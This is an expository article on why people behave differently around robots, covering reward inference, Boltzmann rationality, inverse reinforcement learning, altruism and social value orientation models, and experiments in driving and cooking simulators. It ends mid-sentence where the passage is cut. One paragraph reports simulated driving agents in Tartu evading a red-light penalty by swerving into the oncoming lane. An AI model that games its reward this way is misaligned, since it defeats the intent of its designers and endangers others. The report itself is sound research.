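# Why people behave differently around robots, and how far reward inference explains it

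## Shared tasks, reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

Human-robot interaction studies how people and robots work, move and communicate in the same space. Its multi-agent branch deals with more than two agents, whether one robot among several people, one person among several robots, or a mixed team. Interaction is already difficult with two agents, because the best action for each depends on what the other is about to do. This is the case when one car merges in front of another, when a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a corridor, and when two cooks share a simulated kitchen.

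People in these situations act differently. Some drivers let a robot car in and others close the gap, and a robot that has to plan around them needs some idea of why. Some researchers think that people want different things, and that a robot can work out what each person wants by watching. Others attribute the difference to how people reason, or to the customs a group has settled on. A robot may also be able to predict people well enough without working out what they want.

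"Acting differently" can mean several things. Two people can respond differently to the same robot car, one braking and the other speeding up. One person can change over time, because she is late today or because she has met this robot twenty times and knows that it always stops. A person's behavior can also depend on the group she is in, so that she acts one way among colleagues and another among strangers. Each kind of difference needs its own kind of data. If a thousand pedestrians each pass a robot once, a log of their behavior can't show whether they have different but steady habits or are all alike and vary from day to day. Researchers have to observe the same people repeatedly to tell these apart, and in different company to see the effect of the group.

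Robots that take the initiative with people in groups are often designed to treat each person as a separate target. Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 studies of such robots in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* and found this design in 38 of them. They cite an earlier observation that when a robot approaches people sitting together, the people exchange glances and negotiate attention among themselves before they turn to it. A robot that models only individuals can misread a glance at a companion as loss of interest. People also conform to groups of robots, according to the research surveyed in *M2HRI* (2026), and in-group and out-group relations among the robots change how far people trust them and follow their instructions.

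### Markov games

The usual mathematical model of a shared task is the Markov game, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as several agents interacting in one changing environment, possibly with competing objectives. At each step the world is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. Each agent picks an action, such as braking or accelerating. The combined actions and chance determine the next state, and each agent $i$ receives a reward from its own reward function $R_i$. Each agent aims for a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

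A policy, written $\pi_i(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. An observer can estimate the policy directly by counting how often people take each action in each state. The observer cannot estimate the reward function this way, and much of the argument about human behaviour around robots concerns how to infer it from the policy.

Researchers commonly write the reward function as a weighted sum of features:

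$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

Each feature $\phi$ measures something about the situation, such as seconds of delay or closeness to another car, and each weight $w$ is how much the agent likes or dislikes it. In this notation, two drivers who want different things have the same features but different weights.

For a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. This definition no longer works when several agents have separate rewards, because how good one agent's policy is depends on the others' policies. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that this is why Markov games need the notion of an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that in a Nash equilibrium, "no player has anything to gain by changing only her own policy." For example, if a human and a robot meet at a narrow door and colliding is worse than waiting,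 it is an equilibrium for the human to go and the robot to wait. An equilibrium is a property of a set of policies, and the policies of two strangers who have just met are not guaranteed to form one.

### Boltzmann rationality

People are not perfect optimisers, so a model that expects the best action every time will fail on the first mistake it sees. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and carries on from there. The model then sets

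$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. Better actions are exponentially more likely. The parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the agent picks the best one: at $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the agent always chooses the best. Between two actions whose values differ by one unit, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better, and $\beta = 3$ gives about 20 to 1.

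*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for using an exponential rather than some other curve. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. The probability distribution that fits this description and adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of $\beta$.

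This is an argument from ignorance, so it holds only when we know nothing more about a person's errors. If those errors have a pattern, the model needs further assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects on these grounds that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the optimum. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, found that a Boltzmann model approximates many known systematic biases tolerably well, provided that the robot estimates $\beta$ from data instead of assuming it. Setting $\beta$ too high did particular damage, because the robot then mistook slips for preferences. The Boltzmann model remains the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human choice.

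Villin and Dimitrakakis extend the same idea to several agents in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They use the quantal response equilibrium, a noisy version of the Nash equilibrium in which every agent follows the Boltzmann formula given what the others are doing.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

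Inferring an expert's reward function, rather than copying the expert's actions, can help a robot apply what it learns to new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot copies the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a particular junction but has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, it might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

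Several reward functions always fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good), so an IRL method needs a way to choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one that is still in use. Take a trajectory $\zeta$, meaning one complete run of states and actions, and add up its features along the way: so many miles of motorway, so many left turns. Call these totals the feature counts $f_\zeta$. With weights $w$, the reward of the whole trajectory is $w \cdot f_\zeta$, and its probability is

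$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. There is no separate $\beta$ because the overall size of the weights does its job. Among all distributions with the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, this is the one that expresses no other preference between trajectories.

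Learning means finding the weights under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood turns out to be a plain difference, so each step of the algorithm, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\bar f_{\text{demo}} - \bar f_{w})$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{demo}}$ is the average feature count in the demonstrations and $\bar f_{w}$ is the average that the current weights predict. If a feature's average count is higher in the demonstrations than predicted, its weight increases.

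In an invented example, a driver at a merge can either wait for a gap, which adds one unit of delay, or squeeze in, which adds one unit of risk. In 100 recorded merges she waits 30 times, so the demonstrations average 0.3 units of delay and 0.7 of risk. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 0.5 of each. One update with $\alpha = 1$ moves the weight on delay to −0.2 and the weight on risk to +0.2, which lowers the predicted share of waiting from 50% to about 40%. Further updates lower it to 30%, where the model's averages match the demonstrations and the weights stop changing. The weight on risk is then about 0.85 higher than the weight on delay. Under this method, that difference means the driver minds delay more than risk.

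Matching feature counts is enough for imitation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward under any weights, including the demonstrator's true ones. The learner therefore does as well as the demonstrator without having to know what the demonstrator wanted. This is a limitation when a robot is meant to infer why someone squeezed in, because matching that person's feature counts doesn't establish their reasons.

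Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by its type, speed, number of lanes and turns, learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the rest. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The closest competing IRL model reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning a reward rather than from the particular method used to learn it.

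Two features of that experiment make it easier than a shared task. The researchers fitted one reward function to all 25 drivers, which averaged out the differences between them, and they modelled each driver as alone on a fixed road network. The formula above is exact only when the outcomes of actions are certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. At a merge, most of the uncertainty is about what the other driver will do, and it affects behaviour a lot. Multi-agent IRL is designed to handle this kind of uncertainty.

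### A kitchen and a doorway

Much of the experimental work on shared tasks uses Overcooked, a cooking video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, and carry the soup out on a dish for a shared reward of 20 points. The game has five kitchens that are difficult in different ways. For example, the cooks keep colliding in one, and neither can serve a soup alone in another. Although the players share a score, they may have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who, in a version of the game with tomatoes, dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes.

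Overcooked is too large to solve on paper. A doorway is not, and it is a real problem for mobile robots: *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) calls such meetings common, and *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a narrow doorway among its five test scenarios. In that protocol, the robot has to wait if the human gets there first. Suppose instead that a human and a robot reach the door at the same moment, and each must decide at once whether to go or wait. The human's payoffs are these:

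| | Robot waits | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human goes** | 0 | −c |
| **Human waits** | −d | −d |

The penalty for delay is $d$, and the penalty for a collision is $c$ for the human and $c_R$ for the robot. The human does not know what the robot will do and expects it to go with probability $p$.

She may also care what happens to the robot. Villin and Dimitrakakis model this with an altruism level $L$, the weight an agent puts on another's reward relative to its own. At 1 she values the robot's reward as much as her own, at 0 she ignores it, and at −1 she values harm to the robot as much as benefit to herself. A collision is therefore worth $-c - L c_R$ to her.

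If she goes, the robot waits with probability $1-p$, which costs her nothing, and goes with probability $p$, which means a collision:

$$U(\text{go}) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\,(-c - L c_R) = -p\,(c + L c_R)$$

If she waits, she pays for the delay whatever the robot does:

$$U(\text{wait}) = -d$$

The advantage of going over waiting is the difference:

$$D = U(\text{go}) - U(\text{wait}) = d - p\,(c + L c_R)$$

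(The robot may dislike waiting too. If it waits, though, it pays for that delay whether the human goes or not, so the cost appears in both lines and cancels.)

It remains to turn the advantage into a probability. With two actions, the Boltzmann formula reads

$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(\text{go}))}{\exp(\beta\, U(\text{go})) + \exp(\beta\, U(\text{wait}))}$$

and dividing the top and the bottom by $\exp(\beta\, U(\text{go}))$ leaves

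$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta D)}$$

For example, let $d = 2$, $c = 10$, $c_R = 5$, $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. A human who does not care about the robot ($L = 0$) has $D = 2 - 0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and goes 73% of the time. One who values the robot's reward as much as her own ($L = 1$) has $D = 0.5$ and goes 62% of the time.

The doorway example is much simplified. Neither the human nor the robot waves the other through or gets a second look, and the human is assumed to know how bad a collision would be for the robot. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly assume that agents know each other's rewards, which they say they need because behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned about each other. The example does separate what the human wants, which includes the costs $d$ and $c$ and the altruism level $L$, from what she believes about the robot ($p$) and how reliably she acts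 on those wants and beliefs ($\beta$).

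## The view that people act differently because they want different things

At the doorway, wanting different things can alone make people behave very differently. Suppose everyone expects the robot to go half the time ($p = 0.5$), the human and the robot each lose 6 units in a collision ($c = c_R = 6$), and $\beta = 1$. A selfish person in a hurry, who loses 4 units by waiting, has $D = 4 - 0.5 \times 6 = 1$ and goes 73% of the time. A selfish person with time to spare, who loses 1 unit by waiting, has $D = 1 - 3 = -2$ and goes 12% of the time.

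Concern for the robot can cancel out the hurry. If the hurried person values the robot's reward as much as her own ($L = 1$), she loses 12 units in a collision instead of 6, so $D = 4 - 6 = -2$ and she also goes 12% of the time. Hostility has the opposite effect. If an unhurried person has $L = -1$, the robot's loss in a collision offsets her own, so she goes as often as the selfish person in a hurry.

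| Person | Cost of waiting ($d$) | Altruism level ($L$) | Advantage of going ($D$) | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, selfish | 4 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Unhurried, selfish | 1 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Hurried, altruistic | 4 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Unhurried, hostile | 1 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

A robot that only counts how often people go cannot distinguish the hurried altruist from the unhurried selfish person, but the two behave differently when the situation changes. If engineers armour the robot so that collisions no longer damage it ($c_R = 0$), the hurried altruist only has to worry about being hurt herself and goes 73% of the time, while the unhurried selfish person still goes 12% of the time.

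Someone who knows a person's $d$ and $L$ can therefore predict how she will act at a new doorway. The same explanation covers a person whose behavior changes from day to day, since being late may raise her $d$ from 1 to 4.

There is also evidence that people care about each other's payoffs. Villin and Dimitrakakis cite work by the economists Charness and Rabin, who found that people tend to raise the group's total payoff even when this lowers their own. Villin and Dimitrakakis add that studies of this kind have used only surveys and stylised economic games, which are very different from merging in traffic or passing in a corridor.

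### Altruism levels and SVO angles

In a group of $n$ agents, Villin and Dimitrakakis write the reward that agent $i$ acts on as

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{L_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, what it would want if nobody else mattered to it. The second term is the altruism level times the other agents' average intrinsic reward. With two agents, the formula reduces to the one in the doorway example.

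The model covers both pure conflict, where every agent has $L = -1$ and the rewards add up to zero, and perfect teamwork, where every agent has $L = n-1$ and they all have the same reward. A person in the model can also act differently in different company without any change in her character. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that her altruism level is the same whoever she is with, but the sum runs over whoever is present, so she may hold back among colleagues who hate waiting and go ahead among strangers who don't mind it.

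Psychologists describe the same trade-off with social value orientation (SVO), which is an angle $\theta$ rather than a weight:

$$R_i = \cos(\theta_i)\, r_i + \sin(\theta_i)\, \bar r_{-i}$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs itself and the others equally, and at 90° it cares only about the others. Negative angles describe competitive agents, who gain when others lose. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), which uses SVO in agents built to work with people, traces this form to a model of human preferences by the psychologists Griesinger and Livingston.

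Dividing the formula by $\cos\theta$ converts the angle into an altruism level, $L = \tan\theta$. An angle of 45° therefore corresponds to an altruism level of 1, but the two are not quite interchangeable. At 45° both weights are about 0.71 instead of 1. This shrinks all the rewards, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. The hurried altruist at the doorway goes 12% of the time if we write her concern as $L = 1$ and 20% of the time if we write it as 45° and keep $\beta$ the same.

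The same number can also mean different things in different papers. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) gives each driver a coefficient from 0 (wholly egoistic) to 1 (wholly altruistic), so a driver with a coefficient of 1 is much more selfless than a driver with an altruism level of 1.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle as a target. Their agents measure the actual split of reward between themselves and the others, also as an angle, and pay a penalty for any distance from the split they prefer:

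$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert \theta_i - \theta_{\text{actual}} \rvert$$

With a target of 45°, such an agent dislikes doing either better or worse than the others. An agent that uses the weighted sum at 45° cares only about the total, not who gets it. Although both agents have an SVO of 45°, they can want quite different outcomes.

### How one person's wants change what others should do

So far the robot has gone half the time regardless of whom it meets, but a robot that learns about people will adapt to them. Suppose that the robot loses 2 units if it waits and 6 if it collides, and that it doesn't care about the human's reward. If the human goes with probability $q$, the robot gains $2 - 6q$ on average by going rather than waiting, so its best response is to go when the human goes less than a third of the time and to wait otherwise.

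The robot should wait for the hurried selfish person, who goes 73% of the time, and go when it faces the unhurried one, who goes 12% of the time. With its own $\beta$ of 1, the robot goes 8% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second. Its reward is the same in both cases, and the difference in its behaviour comes entirely from what the other party wants.

Once the hurried person learns that the robot goes only 8% of the time, she goes 97% of the time, up from 73%. The unhurried person, who now expects the robot to go 78% of the time, goes 2% of the time, down from 12%. A 3-unit difference in the penalty for waiting produced a gap of 61 percentage points when the robot ignored that difference, and one round of mutual adjustment widens the gap to 95 points. Modest differences in what people want could therefore explain very large differences in how they behave.

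Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, worked out how much differences in what players want can change their behavior in two-player games where each player's cost is a quadratic function of both players' actions. They gave each player a social value orientation (SVO) angle, which represents how much that player cares about the other, and solved for the Nash equilibrium as the angles vary. In some games the equilibrium stays within fixed bounds whatever the angles are. In others it goes to infinity near certain angles, because finding it requires inverting a matrix that depends on the angles, and at those angles the matrix has no inverse. Near them, a slight change in how much one player cares about the other greatly changes both players' actions. The analysis covers players who care about each other to some extent, so even well-meaning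 pairs can behave in extreme ways.

### Simulated groups with assigned preferences

The clearest evidence that rewards cause differences in behaviour comes from simulated agents, because researchers can set an agent's altruism level and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real person.

McKee and colleagues used two five-player games. In one, apples grow back only near other apples, so a player who takes the last apple in a patch destroys it for good. In the other, apples grow only while somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing by itself. They trained populations of 30 agents with various SVO angles, then picked one mixed population for each game and recorded 100 episodes.

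Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple alone. They also behaved differently in ways that weren't part of the reward. They kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches, and went to clean the river while there were still apples to pick. All the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their angles specified.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained two sets of four agents in three two-player games. One set had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and the other was all selfish. The selfish agents behaved much like each other in every game, while those with different angles behaved differently from one another, and more cooperatively as the angle rose.

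One of the games was Chicken, which resembles the doorway. Each player can swerve or go straight. Going straight scores highest if the other player swerves, but the worst outcome is that both go straight. Madhushani and colleagues trained a further selfish agent against each group. The one trained against the agents with different angles learned to swerve for partners who went straight and to go straight at partners who swerved. The one trained against the four selfish agents learned a mixture of both moves and used it on everyone. In the Prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the partner scores highest whatever the partner does, the added agents betrayed everyone. What one agent wants changes another's best response only in games where that response depends on what the partner does.

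Learning to adapt did not always help. In Chicken with unfamiliar partners, the agent trained with varied partners scored 0.70 on a scale from worst to best, while the one trained with selfish partners scored 0.75. Most of the test partners tended to go straight, so there was little to adapt to. In Stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly, the agent trained with varied partners scored higher, 0.88 to 0.86.

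McKee and colleagues also found a case that doesn't fit the view. They trained some populations in which every agent was an altruist with the same angle of 90°, yet most of the agents did the work and a few collected the apples. On a scale where 1 means that all agents earn the same and 0 means that one agent earns everything, these populations scored 0.29 in the apple-patch game, while populations of identical 45° agents scored 0.97. Every agent wanted others to have the apples, but some agents still had to take them. The agents settled into these roles during training, and nothing in their rewards explains why one agent rather than another became a collector.

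### Drivers with random reward weights

The largest experiment with assigned rewards used Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow by self-play, meaning that a copy of the policy being trained controls every vehicle. If all the copies had the same reward, the policy would only meet drivers like itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this with reward conditioning, which gives the policy its reward weights as an input so that one network can drive according to many reward functions.

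At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of weights for every driver. The penalty weight for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, and the one for crossing a stop line at a red light ranges from 0 to 1. Other weights cover leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and keeping to the lane. Each driver's network receives that driver's own weights, the nearby road, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not the other drivers' weights or destinations. A driver at a merge therefore has to judge from the other car's movement how much its driver wants to avoid a collision, roughly as human drivers do.

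The simulation ran 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 vehicles in each. The drivers covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Some became cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic.

The resulting policy used no human driving data, and it beat the previous best systems on three standard driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, which uses scenarios from recorded city driving, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system trained on human data and 0.72 for the recorded drivers.

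In a long simulator test, the Gigaflow drivers averaged 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver in that test the same reward weights, which favored safety, so the result is weak evidence that the drivers can cope with people who want different things. The benchmark results are better evidence, although simple rules controlled most of the other cars in those tests.

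Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also checked which weights matter most. They ran the policy through the same scenarios with 200 random sets of weights, clustered the resulting paths, and measured how well each weight predicted the cluster. The best predictor was the driver's preferred position within the lane, followed by how close it had to come to its destination, and then the weights for lane-keeping and comfort. The collision weight was not among the top six. Much of the visible variety among these drivers therefore came from habits of steering and positioning, which count as wants in the formal sense but have little to do with how a driver treats others.

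Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, studied collisions directly. They trained a similar policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 vehicles in each 200 by 200 metre area. They drew each driver's collision weight uniformly between 0 and 1, then recorded events during the last tenth of training and sorted them by the weights of the drivers involved.

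Pairs in which both drivers had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions. One careless driver was enough to raise the risk. A driver with a weight below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would contain such a driver by chance. When one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that both drivers need to act to avoid a collision, so a careful driver can do only so much alone. Some of the excess may also come from the simulation's rules. A collision ended the drive for drivers with weights of 0.5 or more, while the others carried on and could collide again.

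Drivers who put a very low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a weight of 0.25 there was no further difference. Drivers with weights of 0.3 and 0.9 stayed on the road equally well despite their different preferences, presumably because there is little to gain by leaving it. Lane position, by contrast, followed the assigned preference closely over almost the whole range.

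The Tartu drivers also pursued rewards that nobody intended. The penalty for running a red light applied only to cars that crossed a line painted across their own lane, so some drivers learned to go around it by swinging into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in a benchmark test. This behaviour is strong evidence that the reward drives what the drivers do, but an observer might wrongly conclude that they prefer the oncoming lane.

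### Cooks with hidden preferences

Driving simulators contain no people, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* applies the same idea to the cooking game Overcooked and tests it with human partners. Its method is called hidden-utility self-play. Earlier methods trained an agent with a varied pool of partners, but every partner was trying to earn the game's score, so in a kitchen where onion soup was the quickest way to score, they all cooked onion soup. An agent trained with them had never encountered a partner who preferred tomatoes. When its human partner started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

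Hidden-utility self-play builds its partners in these steps:

1. List the events that a player might care about, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup.
2. Give each event a random weight from a short list. In the simpler kitchens, putting an onion in the pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. The weighted sum is the partner's hidden reward.
3. Train two players together, one to maximise the game's score and the other to maximise the hidden reward. Keep the second as a biased partner.
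4. Repeat until there are 36 biased partners. Start a selection with one of them at random, and keep adding the partner whose event counts differ most from those already chosen, until there are 18.
5. Add 18 partners that do pursue the game's score, at various stages of their training.

The final agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this pool. It has to work out what kind of partner it has from the partner's moves.

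The selection in step 4 mattered because many different hidden rewards led to the same behaviour, so the random weights alone produced less variety than intended. Without the selection, the final agent's score with simulated human partners fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89 in the most complex of the three onion-only kitchens.

The agent had by far its largest advantage with a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in the pot. It scored 278, while three agents trained with score-seeking partners scored between 16 and 23. With some other scripted partners, including one that split its time between placing ingredients and delivering soup, the agents' scores did not clearly differ.

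The human trial had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and over 90% had never played the game. They first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. In four kitchens they clearly preferred the agent trained with biased partners. In the fifth, a narrow ring where players keep blocking each other, they ranked one of the other agents higher.

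Teams scored about the same with all four agents in the two simplest kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, teams with the agent averaged 383 points, and teams with the other three averaged between 317 and 324. In the kitchen where onion soup is best, some people chose tomatoes anyway. The agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot an average of 1.4 times per game, while the other three never did. It also did about as well as they did with people who cooked onions, so preparing for unusual preferences reduced its performance only slightly, if at all.

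### From simulated preferences to human ones

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the simulated agents their rewards, so we know what made those agents differ. The experiments show that different rewards can produce cautious and reckless drivers, or cooks who avoid onions, but not that human drivers and cooks differ for this reason.

The human trial in Overcooked comes closest to settling whether people act differently because they want different things, but it leaves the question open. Some volunteers cooked tomato soup where onion soup would have scored more. They may have liked tomatoes, or they may not have noticed how much longer tomato soup takes, since nearly all of them were new to the game. An agent that is ready for people who cook tomato soup will help in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

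Being able to find a hidden reward for someone's behaviour doesn't support this view, because one can always be found. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proves that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. Even a reward of zero everywhere works, because it fits any behaviour. The result is useful for generating varied partners, since it guarantees that rewards can express any steady habit. But it also means that no steady habit could be evidence against a hidden-reward explanation of people.

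The Gigaflow team did not rely only on rewards to vary how its simulated drivers behaved either. It made as many as 5% of them occasionally blind to other vehicles, to imitate inattention, and had up to 10% brake at random moments. A real driver who pulls out in front of a robot may put little weight on avoiding collisions, or may not have seen the robot.

A difference in beliefs can also look like a difference in wants. Suppose the hurried selfish person at the doorway, with $d = 4$ and $L = 0$, is certain that the robot will go, so that $p = 1$. Then $D = 4 - 6 = -2$, and she goes 12% of the time, the same rate as the hurried altruist and the selfish person with time to spare.

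## How different rewards are recovered from demonstrations

Fitting a single reward to many people, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi drivers, can misdescribe every one of them. Suppose one driver waits for a gap in 90% of her merges and another in 10% of his. Together they wait half the time, so a shared reward gives delay and risk equal weight and predicts that each driver waits half the time. If we fit the drivers separately, her reward penalizes risk by 2.2 more than delay, and his does the reverse.

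Fitting each person separately is also a problem, because a robot usually has little data on any one person. If a driver has merged three times and waited each time, the weights that best fit her record are infinitely far apart, because with any finite gap the model would predict that she sometimes doesn't wait. Methods that recover many rewards therefore combine data from different people, and differ mainly in what they combine.

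### A few types of partner

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) combined data from people of the same type. They had observed that people working in teams follow only a few high-level strategies, even on complex tasks. In their main test, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Eighteen people showed the robot what they wanted it to do by swapping roles with it and doing the drilling themselves, three times each.

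The method has these steps:

1. Describe each type by a table of how often one action follows another, such as how often drilling follows the placing of a screw. Start with random tables.
2. Assign each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable. Recompute each table from the demonstrations assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.
3. Do this for every number of types from 2 to 10, and keep the number that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.
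4. Run IRL on each type's demonstrations. Nikolaidis and colleagues used an algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which builds up a mixture of policies until its average feature counts match the demonstrated ones.
5. Give the robot a probability for each type, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule as its partner acts.

For the last step they used a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning model in which the robot can see the state of the task but not its partner's type. Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to two types of partner. The first type wants all the screws in place before any drilling, and immediately reaches for another screw 90% of the time. The second wants each screw drilled at once, and reaches for another only 30% of the time. After the partner reaches once, the probability of the first type rises from 50% to 75%, and after a second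 reach it is 90%. The robot can then weigh the risk of drilling too early against the delay of waiting for more evidence.

Nikolaidis and colleagues left out each participant in turn and learned the types from the other 17. They always found two types, which a human expert labelled "safe" (place all the screws before drilling) and "efficient" (drill each screw as soon as it is placed). The method assigned people to the same type as the expert did 96.5% of the time. This was an easy case, since the two groups were clearly separated.

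They also simulated partners who placed screws at random more and more often. The robot kept performing well, but an earlier method, which built a model from one person's demonstrations alone, got worse. Such a model has little relevant data when that person does something new, whereas a model of a type also includes demonstrations from everyone else of that type.

*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested the method in a larger experiment. An industrial robot held a box while a person brushed one side of it, as if refinishing the surface. The method found four types in demonstrations from 15 people. Another 36 people then worked with the robot in three ways: with the person giving spoken commands, with the robot using rewards an expert had written by hand, and with the robot using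 the learned rewards. The analysis covered 30 of these 36 people.

Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they commanded it. They also found it more responsive with the learned rewards than when it used the expert's rewards. Average times were 103 seconds with the learned rewards, 107 with commands and 111 with the expert's rewards, but the differences were not statistically significant. Compared with commands, the learned rewards saved time at two standing positions and lost time at one where the right commands were obvious.

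Nikolaidis and colleagues had every participant work from four assigned places. The best position for the box depended on where the participant stood, so the same person belonged to different ones of the four types at different moments. The robot inferred what its partner wanted at the time, but this doesn't show whether people differ from each other in lasting ways. The drilling task is slightly better evidence on that question, because participants later confirmed that they wanted the same thing when they demonstrated the task and when they carried it out.

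### A shared goal and a personal style

Clustering ignores whatever the types have in common. The "safe" and "efficient" workers both wanted the screws drilled, but separate runs of IRL have to learn this twice, each from part of the data. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, wrote each demonstrator's reward as a sum instead:

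$$R_i = R_0 + \alpha_i \tilde R_i$$

Here $R_0$ is a task reward that everyone shares, $\tilde R_i$ is the reward for following strategy $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the strategy's weight, which is fixed in advance.

Demonstrations alone can't determine how to split a reward into shared and personal parts. If three drivers put weights of −3, −4 and −5 on risk, with $\alpha_i = 1$, these totals could come from a shared weight of −4 and personal weights of 1, 0 and −1, or from a shared weight of 0 and personal weights of −3, −4 and −5. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the personal part. The personal weights have a total size of 2 in the first split and 12 in the second, so the penalty favors the first.

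Both parts are neural networks, which spares researchers from having to choose features. Chen and colleagues trained them with adversarial IRL, in which a policy imitates the demonstrations while a classifier tries to tell its actions from the demonstrated ones. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstration as

$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp(R_i(s,a))}{\exp(R_i(s,a)) + \pi_i(a \mid s)}$$

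so training the classifier also trains the reward inside it. With the penalty, the objective is to maximise

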